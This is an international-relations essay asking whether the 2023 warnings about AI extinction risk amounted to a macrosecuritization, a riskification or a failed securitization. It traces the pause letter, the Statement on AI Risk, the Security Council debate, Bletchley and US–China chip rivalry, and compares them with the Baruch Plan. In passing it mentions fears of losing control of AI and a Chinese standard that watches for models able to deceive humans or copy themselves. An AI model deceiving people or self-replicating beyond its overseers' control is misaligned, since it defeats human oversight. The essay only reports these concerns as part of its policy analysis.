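# Was the 2023 warning about AI a macrosecuritization, a riskification or a failed securitization?

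## The 2023 warnings about AI and the theory used to classify them

Between March and November 2023, AI researchers, the heads of AI companies and several political leaders publicly warned that artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Elon Musk had already called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). But in 2023 people who were building the most advanced systems endorsed the warning too, and the UN Security Council heard it. In November, the UK Government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on the need for international action on such systems.

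Scholars of international relations study claims of this kind with securitization theory. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside the normal politics of law, bargaining and trade-offs. Three scholars who agreed on the events of 2023 could apply the theory and reach different verdicts. One might see a partial success, since political leaders took up the warning and rival powers endorsed a joint text. Another might see a change in the kind of issue, since governments answered a warning about extinction with a programme of risk management. A third might see a failure, since the companies went on training larger models and leading AI scientists were still urging world leaders to act six months after the November summit. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reports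 that these scientists called progress since the summit insufficient. Few authors have classified the episode outright, so much of the argument has to start from the general theory and the record of the year.

### The events in order

- 22 March: In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter bears that date, although Mila, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), puts the signature of its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at 29 March.
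- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the names include Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
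- 18 July: The Security Council held its first debate on AI, at Britain's initiative. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the makers of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks".
- 13 September: Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, read the sentence of 30 May word for word to the European Parliament. As von der Leyen (2023) went on in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, she proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one that advises governments on climate science.
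- 30 October: President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the development and use of AI. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House promised American leadership in seizing the promise of AI and "managing the risks".
- 31 October: Chinese and Western scientists published a statement from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had met that month at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, quotes their call for coordinated global action against "unacceptable risks to humanity".
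- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, as the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records.

The warnings and the responses to them overlapped. Britain's representative had already told the Security Council in July that the country would hold a summit on AI safety in the autumn, and Biden signed his order a day before the scientists at Oxford published their statement. Several people were also involved in more than one event. Bengio signed both the March letter and the May statement, and he convened the Oxford dialogue with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, had also signed the May statement. So had Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the two experts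 who briefed the Security Council. The other, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed it too. The seven events are therefore not independent signs of alarm, because a fairly small group took much the same message from one forum to the next. How the episode is classified depends on what each forum did with that message.

### How the Copenhagen School defines a security issue

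Securitization theory dates from the end of the Cold War, when specialists were arguing over whether security studies should cover only military force or also poverty, migration and environmental damage. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the theory to a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver of the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, the city that gave the Copenhagen School its name. Wæver had some sympathy with the wider view, but he saw that if everything that harms people counts as security, the word soon covers all of politics. So he asked what people do when they call something a security matter.

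Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Wæver argued that a leader who declares migration or an epidemic to be a security threat similarly moves the issue into a category in which the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs to block the danger.

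Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a full framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The book describes a five-part sequence. Each part has a counterpart in the events of 2023, though some fit more loosely than others.

The sequence begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. In Wæver's early papers this was a representative of the state. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) also included lobbyists and pressure groups, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety count as actors only under that wider definition. Neither had the authority to order anyone to act. Guterres and von der Leyen were closer to the actor Wæver first described, but both passed on a warning that others had written.

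The actor then names a referent object, which is whatever the actor says is threatened and needs protection. This is often a state or a nation, but in 2023 it was humanity. The organisers of the Oxford dialogue wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that its purpose was to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction. Speakers agreed less about the source of the danger. Clark described to the Security Council both misuse, such as a system that understands biology helping someone make a biological weapon, and systems that behave in ways their developers did not foresee. Yi Zeng feared that AI could exploit human weaknesses without understanding what human life and death are.

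The threat must be existential, meaning that it endangers the survival of the referent object. This condition excludes most of what people said about AI in 2023. Guterres mentioned existential risks in a speech that also discussed deepfakes, hate speech and discrimination, none of which threatens the survival of the species. An analyst who counts every worried remark about AI as support for the warnings will find far more support than one who counts only remarks about survival.

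The next element is the call for extraordinary measures, actions that break or suspend the ordinary rules of politics and that the threat is supposed to justify. The March letter called for a government moratorium on a whole line of research, which is at least a candidate for such a measure. The May statement proposed no measures. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, hoped the statement would prompt further thought about policy. Meyer thought the lack of detail had helped persuade the company heads to sign, because it left their options open.

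The last element is the audience, whose acceptance the actor needs. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not expect audiences to agree automatically. They thought acceptance depends heavily on "facilitating conditions", including the setting and the speaker's standing. The speakers of 2023 had an unusual standing because many of them knew the technology better than anyone in government, and some of them sold it. On the day of the May statement, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why people with such grave fears kept releasing and improving the technology. She quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who saw the talk of monsters as a distraction from the companies' own conduct.

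### An example from outside AI

Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates the parts of securitization theory. Tony Blair, the prime minister, was the securitizing actor. He presented Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a grave threat to Britain and its allies, and proposed war to remove it. He had more than one audience. In *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report an analysis by Paul Roe, who found that Blair failed to win the moral support of the public but obtained the formal agreement of Parliament. Parliament's vote gave him the mandate he wanted, so the invasion went ahead.

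The case also shows why a scholar can call something a securitization without saying that the threat is real. Inspectors found no stockpile of such weapons after the invasion, but the securitization had still happened, because the audience that mattered had accepted the claim and the government had acted on it. Balzacq and colleagues make the general point that whether an issue counts as a security issue depends on an agreement between those who make the claim and those who hear it, not on the issue's objective features.

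A real danger may also find no audience for years. Hendrycks gave an example in the press release of 30 May, when he remarked that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. The three verdicts on 2023 therefore have no bearing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. People can agree on whether governments accepted the warnings while disagreeing on whether the warnings were correct.

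Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, but they argue that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy, citing von der Leyen's speech as one example. The scientists who called for stronger action in May 2024, by contrast, took the danger seriously and saw too little progress. Both estimates need some discounting, because critics of the warnings have a reason to stress their influence and advocates have a reason to stress how little came of them. Bareis and colleagues also count a Californian bill among the policy effects, although the state's governor vetoed it. The bill is evidence that legislators listened, but equally that the claim's influence was limited.

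The word "failed" can also mislead, because it suggests a bad outcome. Wæver and his colleagues regarded securitization as mostly bad because it narrows debate and lets leaders escape ordinary democratic control. They preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to normal bargaining, so by their standards a failed attempt to securitize an issue may be good news. Brazil's representative came close to this view in the July debate. He urged the Security Council to be "careful not to overly securitize the topic", arguing that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the better place to discuss it. He still accepted that there was a danger, and in the same speech he warned sternly about AI in combination with weapons of mass destruction.

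### The difference between a move and a securitization

A securitizing move is the claim that something threatens survival and needs extraordinary measures, before any audience has accepted it. Anyone with a platform can make one. A securitization also requires acceptance. In the words of the 1998 book, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Wæver had written in 1995 that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which would make the declaration sufficient. By that earlier definition, the classification of the 2023 warnings would depend only on whether Guterres and von der Leyen were the right sort of elite. Most later scholars use the 1998 definition. Under it, the letters of March and May were at most securitizing moves, and whether a securitization followed depends on how their audience responded.

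That leaves open how much acceptance is enough, a point on which the theory is weak. Balzacq and colleagues list complaints from scholars that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde left the matter vague. The nearest thing to a criterion in the 1998 book is that the claim must gain "enough resonance" for someone to be able to legitimise emergency measures that would otherwise have been out of reach. Nobody needs to have taken those measures yet. For 2023, the question is therefore whether a government could have imposed something on AI developers in November that it could not have imposed in February. Goudarzi gives more than 1,000 names for the March letter and more than 350 for the May statement, and the March letter has since gathered over 31,000. These figures don't answer the question, because they measure how many people joined in making the move, and only indirectly how many of those they addressed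 were persuaded.

A firmer test is whether policy changed, which an analyst can look up. The political scientist Nicole Jackson used it in a study of trafficking in people and narcotics in Central Asia. Balzacq and colleagues object that policy changes by degrees, so the analyst still has to decide how large a change counts. The test also cannot distinguish emergency action from careful regulation, and some of the verdicts on 2023 differ over exactly that. Biden's order, for example, clearly changed policy, and the White House described it in the language of managing risks.

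Thierry Balzacq's 2011 definition raises the same problem. He does not separate normal from exceptional politics, and requires only that an audience come to see the threat as demanding an immediate, customized policy. A good deal of technical regulation can count as securitization under his definition, but not under the one in the 1998 book, because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde make a break with ordinary procedure part of theirs. The rest of this report uses the stricter definition because the three verdicts would otherwise be largely indistinguishable.

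It also matters whose acceptance counts. Mark Salter, whom Balzacq and colleagues also discuss, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, and the 2023 warnings fared differently across them. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. Scientists were divided, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and Bender on the other. The Center said in May that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so its first audience may well have been other experts who had kept quiet.

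Roe's distinction from the Iraq case helps to sort these responses into moral support, such as opinion polls and sympathetic speeches, and mandates, such as a vote or a law. Balzacq and colleagues advise scholars to look for the "enabling audience", the one that can empower somebody to act. In 2023 that audience depended on the measure proposed. It was the laboratories for a voluntary pause, the governments with authority over them for a moratorium, and the great powers for a worldwide agreement, since a rule that left out the United States or China would leave much of the industry unbound.

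Some participants moved from audience to speaker during the year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was part of the audience in March, when the letter asked companies like his to stop, and he criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May he joined the securitizing actors by signing a text that did not include the pause. The British government listened to the warnings in the spring and by July was presenting the subject to other states. Because Altman signed a different demand, these changes do not prove that either participant accepted the original claim, but they make it hard to separate speakers from listeners.

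In the Security Council's July debate, several states took positions between accepting and rejecting the warning. Mozambique's representative accepted it conditionally, favouring an intergovernmental treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. China's representative wanted humanity to be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, but also attacked developed countries for obstructing the technological progress of others. The American delegate spoke of disinformation, bias, cyberoperations and human rights, and did not mention extinction. Russia's representative called attempts to connect AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and opposed any supranational body to oversee it. The move had reached the most powerful security body in the world, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, but the Council adopted no text that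 day.

Macrosecuritization is securitization above the level of the state, in which one overarching threat organises many smaller security claims. Those who read the episode as an incomplete macrosecuritization hold that states named a threat to humanity and partly accepted it, but did not let it govern how the great powers behave. To test this reading, one would look at whether the shared threat changed how Washington and Beijing acted toward each other. Riskification is Olaf Corry's term for treating an issue as a source of possible harm to be governed by precaution over the long term. Those who favour this reading have to show that governments took up the danger in a different form from the one in the warnings. Those who read the episode as a failed securitization have to identify the audiences whose acceptance the move needed and show that they withheld it.

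## First reading: a threat to humanity that the great powers only partly accepted

### Security claims above the level of the state

Long before 2023, the founders of securitization theory doubted that a warning on behalf of all humanity could easily find an audience. They divided world politics into three levels, with individuals at the bottom, states, nations and similar groups in the middle, and the international system as a whole at the top. In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) give two reasons why most security politics takes place on the middle level. States and nations can easily present one another as threats, and a speaker who says that a single person or the whole species is in danger has trouble finding people who will respond.

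Both reasons concern loyalty. In their 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde, Buzan and Wæver explained that a limited group gets much of its sense of "we" from rivalry with other limited groups. Humanity has no rival of that kind, and no government that speaks for it. Citizens who hear that a hostile state is arming know roughly who will respond and against whom, but they know neither when they hear that AI may kill everyone.

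Some security claims have nevertheless reached beyond the state, and the 2009 article deals with these. During the Cold War, leaders on each side presented the other as a threat to a whole way of life, and many smaller security issues, from the status of Berlin to the loyalty of civil servants, were understood as part of that confrontation. Buzan and Wæver introduced the word macrosecuritization for such an overarching claim. They call the pattern of linked claims around it a security constellation.

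Such a claim has to appeal to something universal, and the article distinguishes four types. Inclusive universalism is a belief about how all people should live, such as liberalism, communism or a missionary religion. Exclusive universalism is the belief that one group is superior to everyone else, as in Nazism. Existing-order universalism defends the institutions of international society, for example against terrorism. Physical-threat universalism concerns dangers to humankind on a planetary scale, such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

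The 2023 warnings were of the physical kind, and they lacked the human enemy that had made the Cold War so effective at mobilising people. Because each Cold War bloc had such an enemy, its leaders could use the loyalties that already existed on the middle level. To act on a warning about extinction, the two sides would have to set those loyalties aside. The warning also has to compete with universal claims that do not require this. An American politician who says that the free world must lead in AI is also speaking for more than one country, but treats China as the danger.

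### Why Sears put the great powers at the centre

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wanted to know why some warnings on behalf of humanity succeed when most do not. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on humankind, to address human-made dangers that could destroy civilization or end the species. In his doctoral dissertation, he examined why states so rarely follow such a policy. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) record that he defended the dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, though scholars often date it to 2023. He died on 16 March 2023, six days before the pause letter. The dissertation includes a case study of AI from 2014 onwards, and Sears counted AI among the failures. He reached this verdict before the best-known warnings about AI appeared, so any extension of it to them is someone else's judgement.

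He begins with the fact that no world authority can speak and act for humanity. Only the great powers can do so, and they must act together, because any one of them can keep building what the others give up. A macrosecuritization therefore succeeds when the great powers agree that a threat endangers everyone and that dealing with it comes before their other concerns.

Leaders of the great powers can understand the danger in two competing ways. In what Sears called humanity securitization, the technology or environmental change itself threatens the species, and the remedy is mutual restraint, including limits on sovereignty. In national securitization, a rival threatens the state, and the remedy is to get ahead of that rival or deter it. A leader can see the same invention in both ways, believing that the bomb could destroy mankind and also that the other side may get more bombs, but these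 beliefs support opposite policies. Sears found that macrosecuritization fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

He named three conditions that decide which account prevails: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups that press their view of the threat on the government, and the beliefs of political leaders. Stability matters because a rising challenger makes every concession look dangerous. That condition was plainly unfavourable in 2023, with China closing on the United States in AI. The other two are harder to judge.

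The past cases Sears studied had mixed outcomes. In the tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the issues on which the great powers agreed that there was an existential threat, and international control of atomic energy, climate change and AI among those on which they did not. Belfield questions the success on biological weapons, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If that treaty still counts as a success, great powers can pass Sears's test by signing a text, and a joint declaration on AI deserves more credit than it usually gets. Otherwise, there are fewer past successes and the standard for 2023 is much higher.

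Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but does not bring about a response by states sufficient to reduce or remove the danger. Failure therefore depends on what states do, not on whether an audience accepts the claim. A president who believed every word of the May statement but did too little about it would still contribute to a failure. By this definition, 2023 almost automatically counts as one, because hardly anyone maintains that governments removed the danger. Calling it an incomplete macrosecuritization is a narrower judgment, and Sears's theory attributes what was missing to rivalry between the great powers.

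### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is one of the three cases that Sears studied in detail, and it is the closest precedent for what the scientists of 2023 wanted. It began with more official support than they ever had. On 24 January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to deal with the problem in its first resolution, which both the United States and the Soviet Union voted for. The commission was to make specific proposals for eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments and creating safeguards through inspection, according to the terms of reference reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*.

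That same month the American government formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out a plan. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, their report of March 1946 proposed a global authority to manage every part of the nuclear fuel cycle that could lead to weapons, with individual states controlling only peaceful uses. Governments would not have had to trust each other's promises about the dangerous activities, because only the authority would have carried them out.

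President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the scheme to the UN commission. On 14 June Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between the quick and the dead, a clear securitizing move on behalf of humanity. But he had changed the plan. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

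Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, then discuss controls, with the veto intact. The order mattered because each side's plan would have left the other exposed during the transition. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its research while America still had the bomb, and Gromyko's would have required America to disarm without any means of checking what Soviet laboratories were doing.

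Neither government waited for the outcome of the negotiations. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and the Soviet Union continued its secret project. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

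Sears argues that national securitization displaces the protection of humanity in this way. Scientists had raised the alarm, the United Nations had taken it up and Washington had offered to give up its atomic monopoly, yet each side feared the other's advantage more than the bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about new technologies and found that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Baruch's plan had such support and still failed, so endorsements alone are weak evidence that a macrosecuritization is under way.

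If the Baruch Plan was an incomplete macrosecuritization, the 2023 episode stopped at a much earlier stage. No government proposed handing its leading AI laboratories to an international body that year, and the March letter asked only for a pause.

### Did the great powers share a fear at all?

Sears's account of 1946 assumes that the leaders of both sides felt two fears and that one of them prevailed. Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, builds on Sears but questions how far the governments felt the larger fear. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat that called for extraordinary measures. By the time most of them recognised the danger, armed forces, alliances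 and strategies had grown up around the weapon, and getting rid of it had become very hard. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its dangers are least clear.

Rendall adds a reason why states keep such a technology once they have it. Most people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, but that the destruction would be far greater if it ever broke down. People alive now enjoy the benefit, while much of the risk falls on people not yet born. Each generation faces the same trade-off and has the same reason to accept it. Rendall thinks this pattern is likely to recur with climate engineering and possibly with AI, so his work offers a hypothesis about AI but does not assess the 2023 warning.

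His history raises a question about calling 2023 an incomplete macrosecuritization. If President Biden was half persuaded and Xi Jinping hardly at all, they shared little fear that rivalry could displace. The public record cannot settle this, since leaders have reasons to sound more worried at a summit, and calmer at home, than they are.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) raise a different challenge in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate between 1987 and 1992. They argue that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely, so anyone who says that humanity's time may be running out challenges the system itself. Policymakers within that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, interpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. On this account, the great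 powers could end their rivalry and still not treat extinction as a practical matter. Neither case involves AI, but the idea fits a good deal of official language in 2023, when governments spoke of harnessing the technology safely over the coming decades and seemed to take those decades for granted.

The degree of rivalry between the great powers might explain why some attempts went further than others. The assumption of an endless future cannot explain this by itself, because it was as strong in 1968, when the superpowers agreed on the treaty against nuclear proliferation, as it had been in 1946.

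### Who has applied the theory to AI

Some writers have come close to calling the 2023 warnings an incomplete macrosecuritization, but none has done so outright. That conclusion has to be drawn from Sears's general theory.

Gideon Futerman used the theory in a 2024 essay to criticize *Situational Awareness*, a long and widely read piece by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner had argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a matter of national security and that the United States had to win the race to build it. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the piece and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to a danger from AI to the human species, and three described a race with China. He concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the narrative that had prevailed in the historical failures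 Sears studied, and that this would help bring about the dangerous race Aschenbrenner claimed to be describing.

In 2024, Futerman was criticizing a single author. He did not classify how governments had responded to the 2023 letters, and he thought the matter was still open. He saw the May statement as an advantage because AI companies had publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger everyone, which would make it harder for them to play down the danger later. Oil companies, by contrast, had been able to cast doubt on climate change.

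The companies also found a way to argue against restrictions without denying the threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the May statement, warning the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". This is an example of Sears's second condition, in which a powerful domestic group presses the state to see the threat in national terms. The evidence dates from 2025, however, so it cannot show that the same pressure shaped decisions in 2023.

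*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) comes closest to a general diagnosis. It compares the United States, the European Union and China, and describes "rhetorical convergence and operational fragmentation". The three powers talk about the dangers of AI in increasingly similar terms but govern it in different ways. This matches the pattern in which states name a threat but do not let it govern their conduct. The paper's explanation differs from Sears's, though. It attributes the different policies to each government's administrative institutions, which respond to the threat according to their own habits and purposes, so even two friendly states could diverge in this way. The paper also groups existential with systemic threats, so some of the convergence may concern dangers that fall well short of extinction.

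### What Washington and Beijing said in 2023

American officials did speak of a danger to humanity, though rarely and with qualifications. In a speech in London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then applied the word "existential" to harms that people were already suffering, such as an old man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. An analyst can read the speech as accepting the warning or as trying to shift attention away from it.

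Outsiders gave Congress blunter warnings. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from the United States and China in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told a Senate committee in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards "could be a threat to humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio told the same committee that people might lose control of such systems in as little as a few years.

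In China, too, scientists spoke more plainly than officials. Ya-Qin Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether humanity would have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Yi Zeng said that a future superintelligence might see people as people now see ants. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was much drier. In the passages Wasil and Durgin quote, the government called for testing systems according to their level of risk, supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and insisted that no country should be left behind. China's representative had gone further in July, when he spoke of a "pause button" at the Security Council.

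Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. They show that influential people in both countries voiced the fear, but not how common it was. Most of the strongest statements come from scientists and company heads who were making the securitizing move themselves. Without those scientists and company heads, an analyst has a handful of guarded sentences from each government and both governments' signatures on the Bletchley Declaration.

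The Chinese leadership meanwhile treated AI as a more familiar security problem, in which the main thing to protect was the Communist Party's hold on power. On 30 May, by coincidence the day of the extinction statement, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. The meeting called for better security governance of internet data and AI, alongside efforts to safeguard political security. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 Chinese technical standard that both tells companies to watch for models able to deceive humans or copy themselves and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

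Jinghan Zeng described the national side of this in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). He argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its development. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the regime's concern for its own safety and competition with other great powers all helped this message spread. Zeng thought the policy might backfire by turning Chinese AI inwards. When the 2023 warnings reached Beijing, AI was therefore already a security issue there, with the state as the referent object and falling behind as the threat. That threat called for faster development, whereas the letters described a danger that slowing down could reduce.

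### What they did to each other

American policy had taken a similar turn before the warnings. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. The department's stated reasons included China's use of such technology to modernise its armed forces. These chips are the main hardware used to train large AI systems, so the restriction was aimed directly at China's ability to compete.

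The technology rivalry between the United States and China did not ease in 2023, the year of the warnings. In August Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. That month China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. On 17 October the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules to cover slightly weaker processors that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative the next day, at a forum for China's Belt and Road partners. It opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI, plainly a reference to the American controls. At the end of the month the G7, to which China does not belong, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Two days later the United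 States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration.

These few weeks are the best evidence for the first reading. If the great powers had rejected the warning, they would hardly have endorsed a joint declaration about it while their relations were so poor. But if the warning had come to organise their other security claims, as the Cold War did, it should have affected the chip controls. Washington might have offered to trade some of them for joint limits on the largest training runs, for instance, or Beijing might have asked for such a trade. Neither did so in public, and their rivalry went on as before.

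The timing limits what can be inferred from the controls. They began five months before the March letter, so they cannot have been a response to it, and the national account of the threat came before the humanity account rather than displacing it. The controls do show that rivalry continued through the year, and their tightening in October shows that the warnings did not soften it. But a state can restrict a rival's access to chips and still accept that AI threatens everyone. Some American officials may have seen AI as a threat both to their country and to humanity, and concluded that the safest course was for their own country to stay ahead.

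Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, suggests another explanation for the mixture. He treats export controls as a strategic logic that governments impose on commerce from above, and expects technical cooperation on AI to coexist indefinitely with competition between great powers. He draws on studies of Europe and Russia, which kept trading gas for years while their security relations collapsed. If he is right, cooperation at Bletchley belonged to a separate area of policy with its own officials and habits, and the word "incomplete" wrongly implies that it was an early stage of a process that might have been completed.

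### Whose humanity?

Calling the episode incomplete, as this reading does, assumes that "humanity" is something the great powers could agree to protect, and usually that they should. Hobson and Corry (2023) dispute both assumptions in *Existential security*, a response to Sears.

Hobson and Corry argue that a speaker who names humanity as the referent object is doing more than describing the people who exist. Those who spoke for humanity or civilization in the past often left some people out, and a single category hides how unequally people cause extreme dangers and suffer from them. Somebody also has to decide what protecting humanity requires, and that power will go to those who are already the most powerful. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite acting in everyone's name. As they mention, Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister,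 had recently met leaders of the AI industry to discuss existential risks, so the firms whose products caused the alarm were helping to define the threat.

Sears had seen this difficulty. In a message that Belfield quotes, Sears asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences.

The criticism suggests an explanation for Beijing's conduct in 2023 that Sears's theory can miss. China complained to the Security Council that developed countries were obstructing the technological progress of others. This may have been ordinary rivalry, politely expressed, but a government can also accept that AI endangers everyone and still refuse a remedy that would preserve the existing distribution of technological power. Many poorer countries had the same reason to be wary, even though they had no stake in China's contest with America. Where states resist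 for this reason, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to complete the macrosecuritization.

Hobson and Corry also doubt that the idea of security can be extended from the state to the planet unchanged. Wæver based his theory on how governments talked about national security after the Second World War, a language full of enemies and emergency powers. People who apply the theory to the whole species may carry that language over, or may assume that national security no longer dominates when, in Hobson and Corry's words, they "only wish it to be so". This last point supports the first reading, since it gives another reason to expect that a warning about a threat to humanity would stall among states.

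### Can national security lead to the protection of humanity?

Sears treated the two kinds of securitization as competitors. A possible reply is that a state may come to protect humanity by trying to protect itself. A government that sees AI as a matter of its own survival will assign its best people and its intelligence services to it, and they may discover that an out-of-control AI system would be as dangerous to its owners as to anyone else. Belfield draws a related lesson from Sears's work, that national survival requires humanity's survival and so "existential security is national security". Lewis-Jones (2025) also finds the two "often intertwined" when writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*.

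History partly supports this reply. The United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals when they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1972 they also agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles, which Belfield considers an excellent example of great-power consensus that Sears left out. They had selfish reasons to sign each agreement. Limiting proliferation, for example, preserved the advantage they both had over countries without nuclear weapons. Rivalry between great powers is therefore not enough to make a macrosecuritization fail, and a defender of Sears needs his other conditions to explain why macrosecuritization failed in 1946 but not in 1968.

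The step from one to the other is uncertain, however, and AI may make it harder. Both superpowers had large arsenals by the time they agreed to limits, and neither expected a sudden and permanent victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to superintelligence could leave states deeply unsure about the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken. A state in that position has little time to discover a common interest. The same paper describes the possibility that humanity loses control of AI as "less familiar" to policymakers than the other dangers of a race. If that was still so in 2026, three years of treating AI as a national security matter had done little to spread the fear for humanity as a whole.

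Aschenbrenner expected that a country with a comfortable lead could use the spare time to make its systems safe. Futerman replies that a government that has justified a project by the need for supremacy will find it hard to slow down. He cites the Manhattan Project, which continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

### What would refute this reading

Several discoveries would count against the first reading, though they would not all support the same alternative. The archives may eventually show that Biden's advisers and the Chinese leadership never took the danger to humanity seriously, and endorsed the declaration only to please a host or to avoid being absent. In that case there would have been no partial acceptance, which this reading depends on, and the episode would look like a failed securitization. This is a real possibility, especially on the Chinese side, because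 there is little public evidence of acceptance.

This reading would also be wrong if either government had held back a measure against the other in 2023 because of the shared danger, or had secretly offered to, because the threat would then have begun to govern how the great powers behaved. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

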